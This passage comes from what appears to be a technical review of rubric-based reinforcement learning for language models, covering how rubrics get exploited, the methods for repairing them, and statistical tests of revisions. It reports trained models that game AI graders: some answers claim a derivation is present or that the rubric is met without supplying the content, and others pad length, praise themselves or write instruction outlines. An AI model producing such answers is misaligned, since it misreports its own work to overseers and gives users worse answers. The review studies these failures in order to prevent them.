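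The link between presence criteria and worse answers is only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a system on a rubric with a different balance. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that rewarding part of the target can lower overall quality. They trained copies of a small model to write fiction, rewarding each copy on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. Over 200 steps, performance on the rewarded criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. This rise and fall resembles the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete list.

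A longer list didn't prevent the problem. When Motwani and colleagues trained a system on a complete fixed rubric, its training score rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model didn't consistently improve. AI models judged the stories in these tests too. The experiments didn't compare presence criteria with absence criteria, so they support the general claim that narrow rewards are dangerous more than they support Mahmoud and colleagues' particular explanation.

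### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A system can also get credit without supplying the content at all. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preparing a small model for rubric training. In one, the small model first imitated answers by a larger model that had been given the rubric and told to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. The researchers then trained the small model, which never saw the rubric, on rubric scores from an AI grader, Qwen3-32B.

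One science question required a derivation in statistical physics. The trained model replied that the derivation was presented, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that the response met the rubric criteria. The grader gave this response full marks. A differently prepared model wrote out the actual formulas and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness or compliance in 75.2% of the first model's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same grader rescore the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that earned each content criterion. They also removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. The average score over all 4,096 answers, including those they hadn't regraded, fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

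The new instructions caused nearly all of the drop, since removing credit for bad quotations lowered the average only from 0.422 to 0.404. The grader could therefore distinguish a derivation from a claim to have written one. Its original instructions had required only a true or false for each criterion and included no warning about such claims.

By that stage, training could hardly correct the problem. Training compares answers within a group, and for 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers in the group had full marks. On those questions, the rubric score gave no reason to prefer a real derivation to an empty claim.

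The regrading may have been too strict in places. It barely changed the differently prepared model's average, from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is a weak check on strictness because the search flagged only 1.7% of that model's answers. The problem may also vary between runs. In a final comparison on held-out science questions, two models prepared by imitation scored 0.682 and 0.815 when graded by GPT-4o-mini, which also had to quote evidence. Those scores may come from a different stage of training, and GPT-4o-mini was the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

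Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's answers contained some claims of compliance, which the small model copied and training then reinforced. In another run, they asked the larger model for complete answers without telling it to maximise the score. This time the small model learned a different shortcut, writing outlines. Its answer on why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting contained instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effects on performance. It did neither, but scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, but that wouldn't explain the drop after regrading.

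Requiring the grader to quote the answer catches missing content, but it wouldn't lower the score of the long ibuprofen answer, because that answer contains a passage to quote for every presence criterion in the table. If the rubric also had a criterion for how to take the tablets, the grader could quote the false sentence about meals as evidence.

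## Revising a rubric that serves as a training reward

When a system has learned to exploit a rubric, its developer can rewrite the criteria, change how their scores combine, or vary which criteria count. Researchers tried all three in 2025 and 2026. Most report better answers, but often measure the improvement with another rubric or with the same AI model that wrote the criteria.

### Penalties written after a failure

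The most direct repair is to identify what went wrong and penalise it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of self-praise, where a model claims in its answer that its advice is the most relevant and the grader often accepts the claim.

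Huang and colleagues collected the answers with suspiciously high scores, sorted them into recurring tricks, and wrote a "defence rubric" against those tricks, which they applied in all later stages of training. Their scoring system also allows a veto, which can remove all credit from an answer caught exploiting the rubric. In the ibuprofen example, a penalty of 0.9 only reduced the long answer's score to a tie, while a veto would reduce it to zero.

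Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric made training more stable and let them train for longer, but they give no figures for its effect. Their full method raised the model's average on seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5, but that gain also reflects their choice of data, a two-stage training schedule and a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, so it can't be credited to the penalties. The score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, fell from 83.6 to 81.7. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested the released model separately and also found gains on several open-ended benchmarks and losses on instruction-following ones.

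Another approach is to write the penalties once and add them to every training rubric. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues did this after their models began to fool graders with stray artefacts and wordy self-evaluations. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He and colleagues report that these problems returned when they removed the penalties. This evidence is more direct than Huang and colleagues' because it isolates the change, but it rests on reading examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the tricks appeared with and without the penalties.

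*AdvancedIF* also compares two ways of combining criteria. A system trained with an all-or-nothing reward, which gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion, averaged 58.1 on the paper's own rubric-based benchmark. A system rewarded for the share of criteria met averaged 53.6, although it scored higher on one of the benchmark's three parts. An all-or-nothing reward stops a system from making up for a false statement with extra headings, but it suits short lists of criteria better than long ones. If an answer has a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria, it has only a 12% chance of meeting them all. Many groups of answers would then contain no successes, and the system would learn nothing from them.

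### When a penalty creates a new proxy

Penalising one proxy can lead a rubric to reward another. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its model Kimi K2 describes rules against opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and against explaining why the answer is good. The second rule targets the kind of shortcut that Wang and colleagues later found, in which answers claimed to meet the rubric. But the report warns that its rubric may favour answers that sound confident, because it discourages hedging and disclaimers and rewards decisive answers.

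That is a serious risk, given that Hosking and colleagues' raters missed more errors when answers sounded assertive. It is good if a system stops writing "this is the most accurate answer", but if it also stops writing "I'm not certain about your particular tablets", the patient loses useful information. A better rule would penalise claims about the answer's quality without penalising statements of uncertainty about the facts. The developer could check the rule with edited pairs of answers that differ only in whether they state a real uncertainty.

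Grading errors alone can make a veto create a new proxy. Suppose an accuracy veto applies to every claim, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of true claims. An answer with 3 true claims would lose all its credit 6% of the time, and one with 15 would lose it 26% of the time. The system could raise its score by saying less, even when the patient needs the extra information. So a developer who adds a veto should check how often it rejects long answers that a specialist considers accurate.

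### Criteria that separate good answers from excellent ones

Once training has removed the worst answers, the rubric mostly has to rank good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors in this range matter most. Their model describes each answer by its quality percentile among the answers the original system writes. Training makes high-scoring answers exponentially more likely, so the average quality afterwards is

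$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

Here $u$ is the percentile of the answer's rubric score, and $q(u)$ is the true quality percentile of an answer with that score. A smaller $\beta$ means heavier optimisation. The result is also the chance that an answer from the trained system is better than a random answer from the original system.

Consider three rubrics. One ranks every answer correctly. Another correctly places every answer in the better or worse half but reverses the order within the worse half. The last reverses the order within the better half. Putting these into the formula gives the following win rates:

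| Optimisation | Correct ranking | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light ($\beta = 1$) | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| Moderate ($\beta = 0.2$) | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| Heavy ($\beta = 0.05$) | 95% | 95% | 55% |

With light optimisation, a developer could hardly tell the rubrics apart. With heavy optimisation, the system stops writing bad answers, so a rubric's mistakes in scoring them no longer matter, but its mistakes in scoring good answers undo most of the gain.

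However, the model assumes that the score depends only on quality, so two equally good answers always score the same. A rubric that gives extra credit for headings breaks this assumption. The model explains why a rubric needs to distinguish good answers from excellent ones, but it leaves out an important source of error, the effect of visible features on the score.

Zhang and colleagues revise each rubric before training, using answers from stronger models:

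1. GPT-4.1 writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria from the question alone.
2. An AI grader scores a pool of answers with this rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers, identifies what distinguishes them, and adds or refines criteria accordingly.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric.

In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the loop added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on rubrics from different versions of the loop. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. The researchers also used HealthBench and PRBench, whose finance questions have criteria written by experts.

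| Rubric | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

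GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubric criteria and judged the results, so the win rates are not independent of the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that differences between the rubric writer's preferences and the judge's wouldn't affect the comparison. The expert benchmarks provide an outside check, and scores on them also improved. But most of HealthBench's weight is on presence criteria, so it may also favor answers that cover more topics, as the rubric does.

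The refined rubrics still made many mistakes among good answers. On pairs of answers from the stronger model, the rubric matched GPT-4.1's choice 40.3% of the time before refinement and 47.9% after it was refined with the varied answers. These figures count ties as errors, so they shouldn't be compared with a 50% chance rate. In longer training runs, systems trained on the best rubrics also eventually declined, though much later than the others.

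The loop would probably not fix the ibuprofen rubric. Its most common change in medicine was to require explicit statements or justifications (16.7% of refinements), while new penalties and prohibitions made up only 6.6%. The loop also relies on differences between strong answers. If neither answer falsely claims that a meal makes ibuprofen harmless to blood pressure, comparing them won't lead the loop to add a criterion against that claim.

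### Attacking the rubric before training

To find faults that good answers don't contain, a developer can have someone write bad answers on purpose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this. For each question, an AI model writes an initial rubric, and then AI models in different roles repeat these steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion despite a serious defect, and names the defect.
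2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The grader checks that the bad answer now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. The system keeps a record of past attacks so that a new repair doesn't undo an old one. In a simple example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says that Paris is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital's name, and the repaired rubric also checks its location.

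The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs from existing benchmarks, with the better answer in each pair labelled. Rubrics written directly from the question scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, with ties counted as half correct. After attack and repair, this rose to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method. Because the labels come from outside the loop, this tests the rubrics' validity, whereas agreement with the model that wrote them does not.

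The attacker has to write an actual answer. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but did not deliberately make them bad. The rubrics also stayed short. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics for about 2,000 user queries. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and attack and repair gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, some of the gain was associated with longer answers. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 27.7% to 39.6%. After a statistical adjustment for length, it rose only from 28.9% to 33.6%. Training on Zhang and colleagues' rubrics gave win rates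 of 40.0% without the adjustment and 31.9% with it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, attack and repair gained almost nine points with or without the adjustment, so length doesn't always explain the improvement.

The quality judge is the weak point because it must detect the defect before anyone can repair it. A judge that accepted the claim about meals would reject a successful attack, leaving the rubric unchanged. For medical rubrics, a pharmacist could write some of the attacks and check a sample of the judge's decisions. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares versions of a rubric on artificial pairs of answers and discourages unnecessary criteria. It has a similar limitation, because its AI comparator can misjudge answers whose quality it can't verify, such as complex code.

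### Adding criteria while the system trains

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues revise the rubric based on what the system writes during training, whereas an attacker has to guess how the system will exploit the rubric. At each step, the current system and an earlier version answer the same question. An AI model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of these answers, lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are removed. The grader scores the current system's answers on the old and new criteria together, and training updates the system.

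The researchers support this with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can push training in the wrong direction:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{E\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update that the true reward would produce, $g_R$ is the update from the rubric, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how strongly the system's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric lacks a criterion for false statements worth 2.0 and one for clear explanations worth 0.5. Adding the criterion for false statements reduces the total missing weight from 2.5 to 0.5, which tightens the bound by a factor of five. But the argument assumes that every listed criterion belongs in the true reward and has the right weight. A new criterion that rewards unnecessary warnings would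 add an error that the bound does not include.

Rezaei and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on general questions and others on expert science and mathematics questions. The AlpacaEval results below come from the general training, and those on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, from the expert training.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
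|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Fixed rubric written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| Same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| Same, plus new criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| Same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| Same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

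Training on the fixed rubric raised the win rate by 16.4 points, but adjusting for length removed the entire gain. The adjustment may also have removed some deserved credit, but the raw win rate is still poor evidence that the answers improved.

Adding criteria from comparisons helped on both versions of the test, although the adjusted gain was only 2.4 to 3.5 points. The fixed general criteria did almost as well after the adjustment but lowered the raw win rate, as one would expect if they discouraged padding. They also required far fewer resources than comparing answers at every step.

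GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so its scoring doesn't depend on a rubric or an AI judge's taste. The best version scored 1.9 points higher than the fixed rubric, but that is a difference of only about four of the test's 198 questions. An outside test is still useful. Criteria drawn from single answers raised the score on held-out human rubrics for the expert questions from 39.2 to 40.9, while accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 36.2% to 33.6%. That drop may be due to chance, but a developer who looked only at rubric scores would have had no reason to investigate.

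New criteria also make training scores hard to compare over time. An average of 0.8 this week may reflect worse answers than 0.7 last week if this week's criteria are easier. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this by tracking progress on a fixed set of questions whose rubrics never changed.

Other methods are more selective about what to add or keep. In *DR Tulu* (2025), Shao, Asai and colleagues trained a model that researches questions on the web. They had an AI model propose new criteria by comparing the trained model's answers, and they kept the criteria on which those answers differed most. *CARE* (2026) looks for an answer that scores close to a trusted "anchor" answer on the rubric but is much worse. It then rewrites the criterion if a loophole in it caused the problem, or adds a new one if no criterion covers the problem.

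### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* changes which criteria count at each training step without rewriting any. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubric exploitation as a form of overfitting, and dropout is an established way to reduce overfitting in neural networks. Before each update, the method removes a new random selection of each question's criteria, often 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

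A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organised", then earns credit only some of the time. An answer that is better on many criteria still does well under most selections. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_{k,i}$ is how far answer $i$'s result on it differs from the group's average, dropping each criterion with probability $f$ adds noise to the answer's advantage with variance

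$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

For a given total lead, this is largest when the lead comes from a single heavily weighted criterion. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as an intuition about why the method might work, not an established explanation.

The paper trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the systems' answers to different questions with different rubrics. These are its scores for the largest model:

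| Subject | Ordinary training, best score | Ordinary training, late average | Half the criteria dropped, late average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Both the grader and the rubrics differ from those used in training, which makes this a fairly good optimisation test. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by the end of the 600-step comparison, versus 21.5 without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a higher score than the late average with dropout. But finding that point requires an independent check during training, and the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training grader.

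The medical result is also less certain than it looks. The paper's largest medical gain, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without. A second run with the same dropout setting averaged 23.1. Almost every other setting had only one run, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance, and dropout helped to some extent in science at all three model sizes.

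Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria all reward the same summary and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit raised the stronger judge's late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the medical model with repeated runs. In the earlier pair of runs, the grouped version scored 1.1 points lower.

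Giving extra weight to the criteria on which the current answers differ most instead lowered the late medical average from 28.2 to 27.0, perhaps because the system was already learning to exploit those criteria. This is a reason for caution about how *DR Tulu* selects criteria, although *DR Tulu* also adds new criteria, while the reweighting experiment kept the old ones. The experiment was also a single run with a simplified version of the reweighting method.

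Dropout can't supply a missing criterion. In the original ibuprofen rubric, both answers met three of the six criteria, and only the long answer met the other three. If training keeps three criteria at random, the long answer scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible selections and ties in the one that keeps only the shared criteria. If the developer has added a penalty for false statements, dropout will remove it about half the time, leaving the long answer ahead on those steps. *Rubric Dropout* suggests, but doesn't test, a version that never drops certain criteria, which would be the sensible choice for safety penalties.

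### Writing criteria before or after seeing answers

Most of these repairs rely on seeing answers. RubricBench, a benchmark for judging rubrics, requires people to write the criteria before they see any answers, so that a polished answer can't influence the criteria. A pharmacist who has just read the long ibuprofen answer might add "lists warning signs" because the list looked useful, even though she wouldn't have thought to ask for it beforehand.

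People often don't know all their criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied practitioners grading language model outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen.

Criteria drift can happen because raters learn what the target requires. Few pharmacists, for example, would think to write a criterion about meals until an answer made a claim about them. Drift can also let visible features into the rubric. The change looks the same in both cases, so the reason for it matters. A new criterion is easier to trust if the pharmacist can justify it from a reference source or from the harm to a patient, without appealing to its presence in a good answer.

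The experiments favour looking at answers when writing rubrics, at least when AI models do the writing. Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics led to better systems than rubrics written from the question alone, and Yang and colleagues' attacks worked much better when they produced complete answers. Rezaei and colleagues got better results from comparing two answers than from reading one, perhaps because a writer who sees only one answer is more likely to turn whatever it contains into a requirement.

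A reasonable compromise is to write the essential criteria first, from the question and a reference source, and save that version. The pharmacist then grades a varied sample, including short correct answers and polished wrong ones, and records each change and the reason for it. If a criterion changes halfway through, she regrades the earlier answers so that their scores don't depend on the order in which she read them. She should also keep some answers unread until the rubric is finished, because a rubric will do well on the examples that shaped it.

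### The evidence for each method

None of these papers reports a direct reliance test. "Partly" in the last column means the evidence depends on AI judges or on another rubric.

| Method | Change and timing | Main evidence | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence rubric, Huang and colleagues | Penalties written after early runs, used in later ones | More stable training, without figures | None shown |
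| Standard penalties, *AdvancedIF* | Same extra criteria in every training rubric | Examples in which the tricks return without them | None shown |
| Refinement loop, Zhang and colleagues | Criteria that separate strong answers, before training | HealthBench 0.300 to 0.351, PRBench 0.269 to 0.302 | Optimisation, partly |
| Attack and repair, Yang and colleagues | Criteria that catch deliberately bad answers, before training | Accuracy on labelled pairs 70.1% to 77.1%; best in 13 of 15 training comparisons | Validity; optimisation, partly |
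| Comparison during training, Rezaei and colleagues | New criteria at every step | Length-adjusted win rate 28.0% to between 30.4% and 31.5%; small gain on GPQA-Diamond | Optimisation, partly |
| Random omission, *Rubric Dropout* | Different subset of unchanged criteria at every step | Late science score 50.4 to 57.4; medical gains uncertain | Optimisation, partly |

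## Testing whether a revision worked

A developer who decides how to judge a revision before writing it is less likely to judge it with another rubric or with the model that wrote the criteria.

### A test plan

1. Fix the target measure before revising. The developer writes down who will decide which answers are better, what they will check, and how large an improvement would count as success. Anyone who chooses the measure afterwards can pick one that happened to improve.
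2. Set aside questions and raters that play no part in the revision. Raters who helped to write the new rubric know what it is supposed to change.
3. Have raters use the old and new rubrics on the same answers, during the same weeks, with the rubric assigned at random. Nvidia's two datasets had no such comparison.
4. Apply the reliance test, then the validity test, then the optimisation test. This order puts the cheapest test first.
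5. Search the new ratings for a visible feature that has replaced the old one.

A developer who tries several drafts of a rubric needs to test the final one on fresh questions. If five drafts make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to help.

Two tools test AI graders by editing answers and checking whether the verdict responds as it should. With *MAWILE* (2026), the tester states in advance how each edit should affect the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses edits that should reverse the verdict, along with longer and shorter versions of the answer that should not change it.

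Before running the optimisation test with judges who don't use the rubric, a developer can try a check from *PReMISE* (2026) that takes fewer resources. An AI attacker reads the rubric and writes answers meant to score well without deserving it. A separate verifier, which sees neither the attack strategy nor the score, decides which high-scoring answers are genuine.

Quality in the test answers also has to vary independently of the visible feature. If the better answer is nearly always the longer one, as in *JudgmentBench*, a rubric that rewards only length will pass the validity test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, looked for this weakness in public datasets by training simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On MT-Bench, a set of human votes between chatbot answers, one such predictor matched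 67.4% of the votes. An AI grader that matches the votes equally often may be responding only to style.

Chen and colleagues recommend comparing a surface predictor with the best agreement people can reach. If two pharmacists agree on 85% of pairs and a rule that picks the longer answer matches them on 80%, a good rubric can beat the rule by at most 5 percentage points. Writing each answer in several styles widens this gap. RM-Bench uses three styles, and the surface predictor matched only 54.7% of its labels.

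The search for a replacement feature should include the opposite of the old one. RewardBench was designed to keep length from favouring the preferred answers, but in its released data the preferred answer is shorter in 59.7% of pairs, so a reward model that simply liked brevity would score above chance. For other features, the developer can repeat the regression from the diagnosis on the ratings from before and after the revision and compare the coefficients. If the developer tests 12 features, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% if the tests are independent, so an edited-pair test should confirm anything the regression finds.

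### Why higher agreement is not enough

Agreement between raters is easy to report because it requires no separate measure of the quality they are meant to judge, but raters who share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

A revision can also raise average agreement by adding easy criteria. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), four raters coded research papers. Their agreement (1 is perfect) was 0.834 on which metric a paper used but 0.536 on whether the paper used it properly. Similarly, almost everyone can agree on whether an ibuprofen answer includes a disclaimer. A developer should therefore report agreement for each criterion.

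In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested how edits to a rubric affect agreement between people and AI graders. They took existing human scores for student essays and for AI answers to detailed instructions, then had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score the same work. The edited rubrics for separate criteria added three examples (high, medium and low scoring) and, where available, background on the task. The AI graders also scored each criterion in a separate request. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of items that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties.

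On essays, GPT-4o agreed with people more on every criterion after these edits than when it scored all the criteria in one request. For word choice in one set of essays, tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554. Without ties, that would mean GPT-4o and people ordered 78% of essay pairs the same way, up from 72%. Llama benefited less. On three criteria for those essays, it agreed with people less after the edits than when it scored each criterion separately using the original wording.

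Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex criteria tend to lower agreement. The evidence for this is weaker because they compared different essay tasks instead of varying the complexity of one rubric. Agreement was lowest on the task with the most complex overall rubric, where GPT-4o had a tau of 0.437, compared with 0.695 and 0.629 on the other two tasks. But pupils argued for an opinion on that task and responded to a passage on the other two, so the rubric may not explain the difference.

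Even the stronger result is only about agreement with human scores, and nobody checked whether those scores were right. In the persuasive essays that Kucia and colleagues studied, human scores rose strongly with length. If the same is true here, the example with the top score is probably long, and an AI grader that learns from it to favour long essays will agree more with the human scores. The human raters also never saw the edited rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether the edits would change human grading.

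Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, revised scoring guidelines using reasoning inferred from human scores that had no explanations. A reasoning model scored each item 16 times, and the researchers kept the first attempt that matched the human score. An AI model then turned the reasoning in these attempts into step-by-step instructions and fuller descriptions of each score level. Four AI graders from different developers applied the old and new guidelines to held-out items. Averaged over eight tasks, tau with human scores rose from 0.316 to 0.361. Agreement among the AI graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.580 to 0.621.

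The held-out items make this a fair test of agreement, but the method keeps any reasoning that leads to the human score. If a rater gave a story the top score because it was long, the model might give it the same score and cite its rich detail. The new guidelines could then list rich detail as a reason for a high score.

Graders may agree less with one another when guidelines improve. In one of the eight tasks, scoring how engaging a story was, the AI graders' agreement with one another fell from 0.883 to 0.810 under the new guidelines, while their agreement with people rose from 0.303 to 0.380. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original guidelines may have encouraged a shared bias, though they didn't test this.

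Graders can also be consistent because they overlook changes they should notice, in which case they would do well on a reliance test but badly on a validity test. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims, changing only the format, tone or word order in some cases and making the claim go further than its evidence in others, for example by deleting a hedge such as "may". Three people independently judged which edits changed how much a sentence claimed. With the scoring cut-off set to limit reactions to cosmetic edits, seven AI graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed how much a sentence claimed. They changed it after 21% of the edits that deleted a hedge.

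### Ways to measure the target

The most direct measure is the judgement of a specialist with enough time and good sources. Niwa and colleagues paid roughly $85 an answer, so checking 200 answers would cost about $17,000. Specialists can also share the raters' bias, like the NeurIPS evaluators who preferred padded reviews. To reduce this risk, the developer can give a pharmacist the claims one at a time, in plain text and random order, without revealing which answer each came from. She can judge accuracy this way, but she needs the whole answer to judge whether it is clear and useful.

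Planted errors give the developer known faults to look for. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) made seven copies of a data-science project and put a different fault in each. Seven AI graders marked the original and every copy three times, using a rubric with 26 items.

| Planted fault | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
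| Invented data, described as downloaded | 14% |
| Adjustment removed from the model but still claimed in the paper | 90% |
| Wrong main finding in the headline | 92% |
| Tests that check nothing | 92% |
| Wrong data source named | 93% |

The rubric required an overall mark of zero for invented data. Six graders applied this rule, and the seventh gave full marks. The wrong main finding lowered marks by only 3 points on average, while a grader's repeated marks for the same final submission typically differed by almost 4 points. All the copies came from one project, so the figures may not hold for other projects.

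A grader may notice a fault but deduct little for it because the rubric gives it few points. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found that AI graders often mention an error in their explanation without lowering the score enough. A tester should therefore record both the score and whether the grader noticed the fault. To check whether a review noticed the fault, *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) gives an AI checker the exact change made to the proposal. The checker then decides whether the review identified either the flaw or a direct consequence of it.

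Planted errors can share the original bias if the person who writes them overlooks the same kinds of fault as the raters. A writer who has read the new rubric may also choose errors that it happens to cover, so someone who hasn't read it should write them. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) plants errors by changing a fact in the source passages so that the answer no longer fits, which leaves the answer itself unchanged, including its length and tone.

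A stronger AI grader is cheaper than a specialist, but it should come from a different developer than the system it judges. In Alexander's main experiment, models scored their own final submissions about 9 points higher than other graders did. Graders from different developers can still share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI graders from different providers were all more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians on a sample of 50 items. A majority vote, with ties counted in the answer's favour, was no closer to the clinicians' judgement.

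Human checks on a random sample can correct some of this error. Suppose an AI grader marks 80% of 2,000 answers as accurate. In a random sample of 200 of those answers, the grader accepts 81% and a pharmacist accepts 72%. The corrected estimate for all 2,000 is $80 - (81 - 72) = 71\%$. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that a correction based on a small set of human labels made tests almost as likely to detect a real difference as if people had labelled everything. Without the correction, even AI graders that agreed closely with people could produce many false differences. The corrected estimate still keeps any bias in the pharmacist's judgement.

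Later outcomes, such as whether patients took the drug safely, are closest to what the evaluator cares about, but serious harm is rare. A developer would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in injuries from 2 to 1 in 10,000. Satisfaction and repeat use are easier to measure, but patients may like long or agreeable answers for the same reasons raters do, as OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests.

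### How many pairs to rate

Suppose that under the old rubric, the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55%, testing at the 5% level. If each rubric gets its own set of pairs, the number needed for each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.45]}{(0.60-0.55)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual verdicts vary under each rubric. Detecting a fall to 50% would take about 385 pairs for each rubric, because doubling the difference cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter.

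Rating the same pairs under both rubrics can take fewer. Some long answers win under almost any rubric, perhaps because they are easier to read, and comparing each pair with itself removes this variation. Only pairs whose verdict changes provide evidence of a difference. If $q$ is the share of verdicts that change in either direction, and $d$ is the fall to be detected, the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(q-d^2)}{d^2}$$

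| Verdicts that change | Pairs needed | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 49% (the two verdicts are unrelated) | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| 45% | 1,400 | 2,810 |
| 30% | 930 | 1,870 |
| 20% | 620 | 1,240 |
| 10% | 310 | 610 |

How many ratings pairing saves depends on who does the rating. If different people use the two rubrics, their disagreements also count as changes. Two lawyers in *JudgmentBench* agreed only 55% of the time. That is a 45% disagreement rate, and pairing saves few ratings in the 45% row. If the same person uses both rubrics, fewer verdicts will change, but she may remember her first choice. The developer should leave some time between the two ratings and randomise which rubric comes first.

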